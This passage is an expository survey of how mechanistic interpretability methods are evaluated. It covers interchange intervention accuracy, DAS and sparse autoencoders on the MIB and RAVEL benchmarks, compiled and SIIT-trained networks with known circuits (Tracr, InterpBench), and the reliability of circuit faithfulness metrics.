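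1. Run the network on both sums and record the activation vector at the same place in each run.
2. Encode both vectors with a featurizer, a map from activations to new coordinates.
3. In the base's encoding, replace the proposed carry coordinates with those of the counterfactual, and leave the rest alone.
4. Decode the result, put it back into the run on 17 + 25, and read off the answer.

The same swap in the program sets the carry to 0, because 0 and 7 add up to less than ten, and the program outputs 32 instead of 42. If the network also outputs 32, the proposal passes one test. An output of 42 would suggest that the coordinates don't affect the result, and 77 would suggest that they contain the whole answer to the other sum.

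Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs on which it works:

IIA = (pairs on which network and program give the same answer after the swap) ÷ (all pairs)

A program is a causal abstraction of a network if the two agree under every matching intervention. Agreement is rarely perfect, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as a graded version of causal abstraction. MIB leaves out input pairs on which the network gives a wrong answer before any intervention.

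How good a score is depends on the pairs of sums used. Half of MIB's addition pairs are random, and in about half of those the two sums have the same carry, so swapping it should change nothing. The other half are pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, which share their tens digits but differ in the carry. An intervention with no effect would pass only the pairs with the same carry and score about 25 per cent. Swapping the carry in 17 + 75 should change the answer from 92 to 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71. A method that copied the whole answer across would therefore pass every pair like this one and score about 50 per cent overall. Only a score well above that is good evidence of a carry variable separate from the answer.

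### Rotations and sparse autoencoders

The simplest featurizer leaves the activation vector unchanged, so each feature is a single coordinate, which this track calls a neuron. This works if the network stores the carry in dedicated neurons, but a network can also spread it across several neurons.

Suppose a vector has two neurons, a and b, and the network stores the carry in the combination u = 0.6a + 0.8b and something else in v = −0.8a + 0.6b. On the base input, (a, b) is (5, 5), so u = 7 and v = −1. On the counterfactual input, (a, b) is (5, 0), so u = 3 and v = −4. Replacing only the base run's u with the counterfactual's gives u = 3 and v = −1, so (a, b) becomes (2.6, 1.8). Swapping whole neurons could not produce this vector, because neither 2.6 nor 1.8 occurs in either run.

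Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such combinations. It starts with random perpendicular directions in the activation space, performs the swap on many training pairs, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to bring the network's answers closer to the program's. The network's weights stay fixed. DAS is a supervised featurizer because it uses the program's answers to learn the directions.

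A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an unsupervised featurizer. It learns from activations alone, without any program to match:

z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the activation vector, z is a longer list of numbers called features, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from those features. The function σ sets low values to zero. Training minimizes the difference between x and x̂ and penalizes active features, so only a few are active on any one input. Researchers hope each feature will then stand for one concept. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, trained an SAE that turns 4,096 neurons of Llama-2 7B into 16,384 features. They note that the reconstruction is imperfect, so decoding alters the vector even without a swap, whereas a rotation is exactly reversible.

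An SAE's features are unlabeled, so MIB learns a mask to find which of them, if any, represents the carry. The mask is trained on the same kind of pairs as DAS. MIB also learns masks for neurons and for the output of principal component analysis (PCA), an older unsupervised method that finds the directions along which activations vary most. All these methods therefore use supervision to choose coordinates, but only DAS also uses it to build them. A final baseline swaps the full vector.

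### Separating the facts about a city

Huang and colleagues designed RAVEL to test whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a method claims to have found the continent feature. The experimenter runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but gives the feature the value it has in "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". RAVEL has a score for each requirement and averages the two:

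- Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the other entity's value.
- Isolate is the share of swaps that leave the other attributes as they were.
- Disentangle = (Cause + Isolate) ÷ 2.

If two cities differ in every attribute, swapping nothing gives a Cause score of 0 and an Isolate score of 1, and swapping everything gives a Cause score of 1 and an Isolate score of 0. Both have a Disentangle score of 0.5, so a method has to score above 0.5 to show that it separates attributes at all. A perfect score may be impossible, since a city's country determines its continent and a model might not store the two separately.

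RAVEL also tests whether methods generalize, using one split with entities absent from the training data and another with new wordings. Huang and colleagues obtained the best results on Llama-2 with a multi-task version of DAS, trained to change the target attribute while preserving the others.

### MIB's results

MIB includes RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities. It also tests a two-step program for multiple-choice questions, which first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the correct option is third in the base prompt, with letters A to D, and first in the counterfactual prompt, with letters W to Z. Copying the position from the counterfactual into the base should make the model answer "A", while copying the letter should make it answer "W".

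The table shows Llama-3.1 results from the 2025 shared task, as reported by Arad and colleagues. Each cell gives the average IIA across layers in per cent, with the best layer in brackets. The last two rows are new entries.

| Method | Position of the answer (MCQA) | Carry | Continent (RAVEL) | Country (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| Neurons with mask | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
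| PCA with mask | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| SAE with mask | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
| Full vector | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |
| DAS with tanh | – | 53 (65) | 84 (89) | 70 (79) |
| DAS with MLP | 81 (94) | – | 83 (89) | 70 (78) |

DAS leads the original methods in every column. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised, because DAS is the only baseline that builds its features for the variable in question. DAS also had the lowest error on IOI, where MIB measures squared error in the logits instead of IIA.

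The comparison between SAEs and neurons is fairer, because both rely on the same kind of mask. In Mueller and colleagues' original results, SAE features averaged 1 to 14 points lower than neurons in all 16 combinations of model and variable with an SAE result. At the best layer, SAE features occasionally scored a point higher. Mueller and colleagues used ready-made SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any method. Better SAEs might close the gap, but these results give no reason to prefer SAE features to neurons when the variable is known in advance.

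Best-layer scores can also overstate how well a method isolates a variable. Swapping the full vector scores 100 per cent on the letter of the answer at some layer in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. At that layer, the vector may contain little else that affects the answer, so a method would not need to isolate the letter to score well. The position of the answer is a harder test, and swapping the full vector scores much lower on it.

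No method found convincing evidence of a carry. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. They suggest that Llama-3.1 may do better because it represents a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma-2 uses a separate token for each digit. The models may not compute a carry, or they may encode it in a way that these featurizers can't capture. A low IIA could therefore result from either a poor method or a wrong hypothesis about the network. This matters less for ranking methods, since all of them are tested against the same hypothesis, but it means the highest achievable score is unknown.

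In the shared task, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues entered two non-linear extensions of DAS. One passes the features through an MLP during training. The other uses only tanh, an S-shaped function that maps values to between −1 and 1. On RAVEL, both raised the average by 8 to 12 points over DAS. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1, the MLP version gained 4 points for the position of the answer and 1 for its letter. The tanh version did not improve on DAS for the carry, and the team submitted no MLP result for it.

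### Benchmarks for SAEs

MIB tests whether a method can find a variable that the experimenter has named. People also use SAEs to discover concepts that nobody has listed, so *SAEBench* (2025) combines several measures of SAE quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of these measures, partly by scoring the same SAE for Gemma-2 five times with different random seeds. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single-run scores that is unlikely to be noise.

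| Measure | What it scores | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | How well a single feature predicts an attribute of a text, such as its language | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, one feature | The same, on 113 datasets instead of 5 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a language model can predict when a feature is active from a description of it | 0.839 | 0.016 |
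| RAVEL, Disentangle | Whether features change one attribute and preserve others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | How much of a classifier's bias disappears when its misleading features are removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Whether removing a class's features harms its own classifier more than others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. RAVEL's Cause score is also noisy, with a smallest reliable difference of 0.075, but its Disentangle score is very stable. If Disentangle is the average of Cause and Isolate, those two scores must have moved in opposite directions from run to run, so that their changes largely cancelled out.

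A measure with low noise can still be invalid, so Chanin also tracked SAEs during training. When the tests removed 500 features, scores for both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. Even at the usual setting of 10 features, the spurious correlation removal score fell for two of four SAEs. On artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, SAEs that recovered those features better tended to score worse on spurious correlation removal when the test removed many features. Chanin recommends dropping both measures.

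The remaining measures can distinguish very different SAEs but are less reliable for similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures showed a difference between variants that clearly exceeded chance. Four of the seven measure how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations, which is close to its training objective and does not show that its features match concepts. The other three are sae-probes with one and with five features, and RAVEL's Disentangle score.

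The measures also rank SAEs differently. Chanin compared their rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.44 for SAEs of very different designs, but only 0.08 for the similar variants. Even two versions of sparse probing, one using a single feature and the other using ten, ranked those variants in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4. A small improvement on one of these measures may therefore be due to the random seed.

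SAEBench only compares SAEs with one another, so the best SAE on it could still score below plain neurons on MIB. AxBench, another benchmark from 2025, includes other methods. It scores concept detection (whether a method can identify that a text involves a given concept) and steering (whether it can make a model's output express the concept). Mueller and colleagues note that SAEs performed poorly against simple steering baselines on AxBench, which is consistent with their own finding. The ranking of the weaker methods is less settled. In Llama-3.1, PCA beats SAEs at locating the position of the answer to ARC science questions (an average of 72 against 55 per cent), but SAEs are slightly ahead on all three RAVEL attributes.

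### Can a flexible featurizer fit anything?

The gains from non-linear featurizers are hard to interpret. PCA, SAEs and DAS all produce what *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) calls linear features, whose values come from projecting the activation vector onto a line, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, every layer has some activation leading to each possible answer, and the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

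In the carry example, suppose a network has memorized every two-digit sum and never computes a carry. Its activation on 17 + 25 still identifies the two numbers, so a complex enough featurizer can compute the carry from them and store it in a coordinate. After the swap, the decoder receives a carry of 0 along with information about the original sum. It can then return the activation that the network produces for 15 + 17. The network then outputs 32, so the test succeeds even though only the featurizer computed a carry.

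Sutter and colleagues tested whether such featurizers can be learned in practice. They used reversible neural networks, which are non-linear but can be run backwards to decode. One small network they tested was trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A linear map did much worse at this network's third layer than at its first, which might suggest that the relevant variables are easier to find early on. With the non-linear map, this difference vanished. The most complex map achieved an IIA of more than 80 per cent even on the same network before any training.

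They also tested IOI on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The hypothesized algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. A non-linear featurizer reached 100 per cent IIA on untrained models of every size they tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can. High IIA with a powerful featurizer is therefore not evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

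This flexibility has limits. One of the algorithms for comparing pairs copies the first object and does the rest in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every map, apparently because the non-linear map was still too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable featurizer exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

### Restrictions, new inputs and random networks

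One response is to allow only linear maps. On the largest Pythia model, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map scored near 100 per cent throughout training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) favours linear maps on the grounds that if a simple map can read some information, later parts of the network probably can too. It also reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do.

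But this restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly. If a model stored the carry non-linearly, a linear method would miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Even the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself.

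Testing on new inputs is a more direct check. The non-linear featurizer trained by Sutter and colleagues had low IIA on IOI when the training and test sentences used different names. It had worked on new sentences only when the names had appeared in training. RAVEL's split by entity and MIB's private IOI names test for the same problem, and a featurizer that has memorized its training examples should do badly on both.

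*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that, in a minimal sense, every suitable network implements every suitable algorithm, but denies that every such implementation explains anything. Its reply centres on generalization, since a good explanation should predict behaviour in new cases. For example, if a model really compares a price with two limits, the same internal variables should still work when the prices change from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. A contrived featurizer gives no reason to expect this. However, the paper somewhat overstates how hard it is to contrive one in practice. It says that reversible networks could not learn the required maps, but they failed only for the algorithm that copies the first object.

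An experimenter can also run the whole method on a network known to lack the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which brain scans of a dead salmon seemed to show responses to photographs of people. It proposes comparing each result with the result for the same architecture with random weights. On IOI, the eight-layer map fails this check because it scores about as well on the untrained Pythia model as on the trained one. The linear map passes because its score improves as the model learns.

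Besides random weights, the paper suggests resetting individual parts of a network, or using checkpoints from early in training, as controls to rule out more specific alternatives. It considers beating a random network a weak test, since several incompatible explanations may all pass it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a program and a network agree exactly under intervention, this does not show where the network represents each variable.

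These concerns apply to the non-linear entries in the shared task. Arad and colleagues say that more controls are needed to show that the featurizers found variables in the model rather than learning to compute them. Reassuringly, the tanh version did as well as the more powerful MLP version on RAVEL, so the gains don't seem to require a very flexible featurizer. The tanh version also didn't beat DAS on the carry, as it should have if it could easily create a variable that the model lacks. Training the same featurizers on an untrained copy of Llama-3.1 would be a more decisive test.

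## Can networks with a known mechanism supply the right answer?

To judge whether a proposed circuit is right, a benchmark needs a known correct circuit to compare it with. Researchers have often used circuits found by hand, but these are uncertain too. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by replacing each component's activation, one at a time, with its activation from another sentence. This changed the answer 2.8 per cent of the time on average for components in the circuit and 0.9 per cent for those outside it, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. The comparison excludes the first MLP block because the original analysis had not studied it, although replacing that block's activation changes the answer almost every time.

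The alternative is to build a network around a mechanism chosen in advance.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each token position separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation selects a set of positions for each position and averages their values, as an attention head does.

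Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. In outline, the program is:

is_x = (tokens == "x")

prevs = select(indices, indices, ≤)

frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

The first line marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input "xacx", the variables take these values:

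| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. Draw it as a graph that runs from the tokens and positions to the output.
2. List the values each variable can take. For is_x, these are 0 and 1.
3. Translate each operation into a component. The test for x becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table. The select and aggregate lines together become an attention head that looks equally at all positions so far and averages is_x.
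4. Assign the components to layers. The head needs is_x, so it has to come after the MLP.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, and stack the components.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. The input takes up 12 dimensions, and is_x and frac_prevs take up one each. Tracr's transformers alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so this one has four layers, and the first and last do nothing. The correct circuit is therefore the first MLP and the second attention layer. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that were also compiled with Tracr.

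Compiled weights are unnaturally simple. Most are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, whereas ordinary networks seem to store many concepts in overlapping directions (superposition). A discovery method could do well on compiled networks simply because the irrelevant components are inactive.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks messier by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as before. The compiled version used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a number, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described it exactly.

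### Training a network to follow the program

Gupta and colleagues wanted to train a network's weights while keeping its mechanism fixed. They start with a compiled network and a new, untrained transformer with more attention heads. They match each working component of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of the new one, and the matched components in the new network form the circuit. Its remaining components should play no part in the task.

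An earlier method, interchange intervention training, uses the swap from the carried-digit experiment as a training signal. If the base input is "aaca" and the source is "xacx", swapping is_x from the source into the base changes the program's output from four zeros to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Training adjusts the new network until swapping the MLP's activation in the same way produces the same output.

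Swapping values only in the intended circuit doesn't test the components outside it. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. The intended circuit is a single component that outputs 3x + 2, and two other components output x and −x, which cancel. When x = 1, the network correctly outputs 5. Replacing the circuit component's output with its value for x = 4 gives 14, which is also correct. The network passes every test of this kind. But replacing the output of the component that computes x with its value for x = 4 changes the result from 5 to 8, so a component outside the circuit affects the answer.

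Strict interchange intervention training, or SIIT, adds a penalty for this. It has three losses, each computed for a base input b and a source input s:

- Interchange loss = difference between the program's output and the network's output after matching swaps inside the circuit
- Strictness loss = difference between the correct output for b and the network's output after a swap outside the circuit
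- Behaviour loss = difference between the correct output for b and the network's output with no swap

The difference is measured by cross-entropy when the output is a category and by squared error when it is a number. For the 16 networks in their main evaluation, Gupta and colleagues updated the parameters after each loss in turn. They gave the first and third losses a weight of 1 and the strictness loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. They trained each network until every swap in the validation data, inside or outside the circuit, had the intended result.

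The full collection has 86 networks. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the underlying programs, and 59 came from an existing set called TracrBench. These programs do things like reversing a sequence, flagging spam keywords or checking whether numbers are prime. The remaining network performs a simplified version of IOI by detecting the repeated name, suppressing it and copying the other name.

The circuits are very small. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) counted 163 components in 84 circuits, about two per circuit, and some circuits have only one.

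### Do the trained networks resemble ordinary ones?

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary ones, trained on the same tasks without constraints on the mechanism. For the counting task, the weight distributions of the compiled and ordinary networks had a KL divergence of 6.87, compared with only 0.16 for the SIIT and ordinary networks.

Gupta and colleagues also checked whether a discovery method behaves similarly on each kind of network. They ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with their averages, and recorded how accurate the network remained. Across five tasks, the results for SIIT networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled ones. Networks trained without the strictness loss reached 0.86. Enforcing a clean answer key might therefore make networks somewhat less realistic,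 though they consider the difference too small to support that claim.

Both checks compare tiny networks with other tiny networks that do the same single task. They show that SIIT removes the most obvious oddities of compiled weights, but not that the resulting networks resemble a language model.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

With an answer key, one can count errors directly. Suppose a network has ten edges, three of them in the true circuit, and a method ranks them as follows:

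| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the true circuit? | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

If the method keeps its top three edges, two of them are correct. Precision, the share of kept edges that are correct, is then 2/3. Recall, the share of correct edges that are kept, is also 2/3. Keeping six edges instead would raise recall to 1 and lower precision to 1/2.

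AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a cutoff. The curve plots recall against the share of false edges kept as the circuit grows. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. There are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a true and a false edge here. The true edge in first place ranks above all seven false edges, the one in third place above six, and the one in sixth place above four. AUROC is therefore 17/21, or 0.81. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

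When true edges are rare, a method can have a high AUROC and still produce a useless circuit. In a network with 1,000 edges, 50 of them true, a method might rank 50 false edges first and all the true ones next. Each true edge then ranks above 900 of the 950 false ones, so the AUROC is about 0.95. But a circuit made of the top 50 edges would contain no true edges.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses structural Hamming distance, which counts missed and spurious edges. The three-edge circuit above has a distance of 2, because it misses one true edge and includes one false one. This measure scores the circuit that a method actually proposes, but it favors leaving out doubtful edges, and even an empty circuit would have a distance of only 3.

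### Which methods find the known circuits?

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by edge AUROC on their 16 main networks. ACDC and EAP-IG scored highest, with no statistically significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing, an older method that learns masks, was a close third when it masked edges and clearly worse when it masked whole components. Plain EAP came last. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen EAP score 91 per cent of the time.

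Conmy and colleagues had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing on a few tasks, most of which had circuits found by hand. On the larger set of networks with known circuits, the difference between ACDC and component masks was clear (p ≈ 0.0004).

EAP may have come last partly because of how the SIIT networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap worked perfectly. Small gradients would hurt EAP, which relies on the gradient at a single point.

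MIB contains one network of this kind, which Mueller and colleagues trained with SIIT for 70 hours to perform the simplified IOI task. It has six layers with four heads each. The table shows each method's edge AUROC on this network beside its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, where the true circuit is unknown. A lower CMD is better.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
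| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| UGS (learned masks) | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Component attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Component attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exhaustive edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

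Exhaustive patching has the best CMD in GPT-2 small and the worst AUROC on the known circuit. It ran on fewer examples than the other methods, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may also do badly because it tests each edge separately when edges work together. Neither explanation fully accounts for the result, since EAP also treats edges separately and scores 0.73. Exhaustive patching's AUROC of 0.28 is also well below chance. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72, so the scores may contain information about the circuit but rank edges in roughly the reverse order.

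The choice of replacement activations matters much less here. Scoring against an answer key involves no ablation, so counterfactual activations lose the advantage they have under CMD, and averages score slightly better. The difference between the two networks may also contribute to this result.

The AUROC column covers only one network, so small gaps in it mean little. Even the average over three random rankings was 0.44, not the 0.5 expected by chance.

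### Is the answer key itself right?

SIIT controls whole components, but the scores count edges. A head can affect the output through its queries, keys or values, and the training doesn't specify which. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a whole head as part of the circuit if any of the three is part of it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a related problem in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* when they converted the circuits for an edge-level test. Copying only the listed edges could leave out contributions that the component-level circuit preserves, so they kept every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit.

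Training can also leave unintended paths. The first version of SIIT swapped components outside the intended circuit one at a time. If two of them carried the answer, swapping either one would change nothing because the other would still supply it. For the 69 networks added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped each outside component with a probability of 50 per cent, so that such backups would often be swapped together.

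Other ablations reveal further gaps. The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, because swapping one input for another leaves the constant unchanged. Setting the component's output to zero removes that constant. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changes 75 per cent of the network's outputs. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable.

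They also replaced all the components outside the circuit with their averages at once, which is close to an ordinary faithfulness test. In the 14 networks that output categories, accuracy ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. In the counting network, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the correct fraction, so the circuit that the network was trained to use would fail a faithfulness test of this kind. Changing so many activations together may push the network into states it never normally reaches. Geng and colleagues use ten of the InterpBench networks to show that the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness.

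A function may have several valid circuits. In the exclusive-or network from Hadad and colleagues, v₁ alone gives the right output, and so do v₂ and v₄ together. If the key listed only v₁, the pair would have a precision and recall of zero. Strict training makes such alternatives less likely because it suppresses everything outside the key, but the key can still contain superfluous parts. In the network that repeats its input unchanged, swapping one of the circuit's components has an effect that rounds to zero. A method that leaves out this component loses recall even though the component is unnecessary.

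### Would success carry over to ordinary models?

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. Gupta and colleagues go further and call InterpBench a worst-case analysis because, they argue, a method that fails on its simple networks won't give faithful results on the largest language models.

EAP's results make that inference doubtful. It came last on InterpBench, apparently because of unusually small gradients, yet it ties for the best CMD on IOI in Llama-3.1. A failure counts against a method only if its cause would also be present in ordinary models. Success is also weak evidence, because a language model performs thousands of tasks with the same components, whereas each of these networks performs one, usually with about two components. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs because their networks have too few concepts to untangle.

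They propose training one network to contain many circuits, and controlling directions within a component instead of whole components. The second change would also let researchers test DAS and SAEs against a known answer. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) suggests distilling algorithms into pretrained language models instead. Model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to follow a hidden rule, can be as large as ordinary language models, but their makers know only the rule, not which components carry it out.

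Extending the existing collection has proved difficult. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied SIIT to 30 more TracrBench programs, and only 8 of the resulting networks passed their check. They then reran the standard methods on 16 held-out networks. Yin and colleagues used InterpBench to test CircuitLasso, which fits a sparse linear regression between activations without intervening on the network. It was faster than EAP and EAP-IG and recovered circuits about as accurately.

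Khan and colleagues used the same networks to build a different kind of test, AgenticInterpBench, in which a language model is given the correct circuit and has to identify what each component does. Every component corresponds to a variable in a program, so the answer key can include its role. In the counting network, the MLP is an "indicator" and the attention head is an "aggregator". The best of four language models chose the right label out of five for 79 per cent of components, whereas always answering "mapper", the most common label, would score 44 per cent. No model scored above 0.59 out of 1 on free-form descriptions of the components.

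They also tested the approach on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, which nobody trained to contain it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly. Because this circuit has no program to check against, the explanations can only be compared with other researchers' published analysis, which a language model may have seen in training.

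## Does a high faithfulness score show that the right mechanism was found?

The correct mechanisms in an ordinary language model are unknown, so researchers usually defend a circuit with its faithfulness score, the share of the network's behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. They may use that score to support three claims of increasing strength: that the circuit reproduces the network's output, that the network relies on this circuit when nobody is intervening, and that no other circuit explains the behaviour equally well. The score directly tests only the first claim.

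### Two paths to one answer

Suppose a network has to pass on a signal s, which is 1 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual. Component A copies s. Component B is a backup that copies s only when A outputs 0. The network's output is A + B.

| Run on the original input | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit containing only A | 1 | 0 (counterfactual) | 1 |
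| Circuit containing only B | 0 (counterfactual) | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 (counterfactual) | 0 (counterfactual) | 0 |

The circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B both have a faithfulness of 1. But B contributes nothing in the ordinary run and becomes active only because the test silences A. GPT-2 small's backup heads for indirect object identification (IOI) behave much like B.

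Now suppose that B always copies s, and that the network outputs 1 if either component does. Both components are active in the ordinary run. The two circuits again score 1, but this time neither describes the mechanism better than the other. Someone who reported only A would wrongly predict that disabling A breaks the behaviour, because B alone is enough to produce it.

### The ablation is part of the question

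Early doubts about faithfulness concerned the way researchers measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that an experimenter has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
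- whether to damage a normal run or repair a counterfactual one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Among seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices.

The original analysis of IOI replaced whole components outside the circuit with their averages at particular token positions, and reported that the circuit recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit using other ablation methods. Ablating edges instead of components raised the score. When they ablated edges at particular token positions, the median was well over 100 per cent, even though this version of the test best matches the original study's hypothesis. Ablating at every position lowered the score. Across all the variants, some results were above 100 per cent and others were below 0.

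The average also hid large differences between sentences. Scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The score is a ratio, so it can become very large when the full network barely distinguishes the two names. A circuit can therefore match the network on average while falling far short of it on some sentences and far exceeding it on others.

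Some of this sensitivity arises because different ablations remove different information. In the compiled network that counts the letter x, the edge from the input to the attention head carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under counterfactual ablation, which leaves it intact. The answer key that Conmy and colleagues used for ACDC included such edges, which is why ACDC appeared to do poorly with counterfactual activations. When Miller and colleagues used a key that matched the ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

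They conclude that a set of prompts defines a task only once the experimenter has also chosen an ablation. Replacing activations with zeros suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name, while replacing them with averages suits one who takes that part of the prediction for granted. Other differences are harder to justify by the researcher's aims. The IOI score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and it depended on the order of the names.

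### Testing a circuit against chance

A score of 87 per cent doesn't say how good a circuit has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests, three of which describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should each do better than the other on about half of the examples. The test allowed a margin of 10 percentage points either way.
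- Independence: after the experimenter removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full network's performance. Any relation means that useful information remains outside the circuit.
- Minimality: removing an edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it. The test required each edge to beat 90 per cent of such additions.

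They applied these tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two were compiled with Tracr, and researchers had found the other four by hand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
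| Greater-than (completing a date with a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

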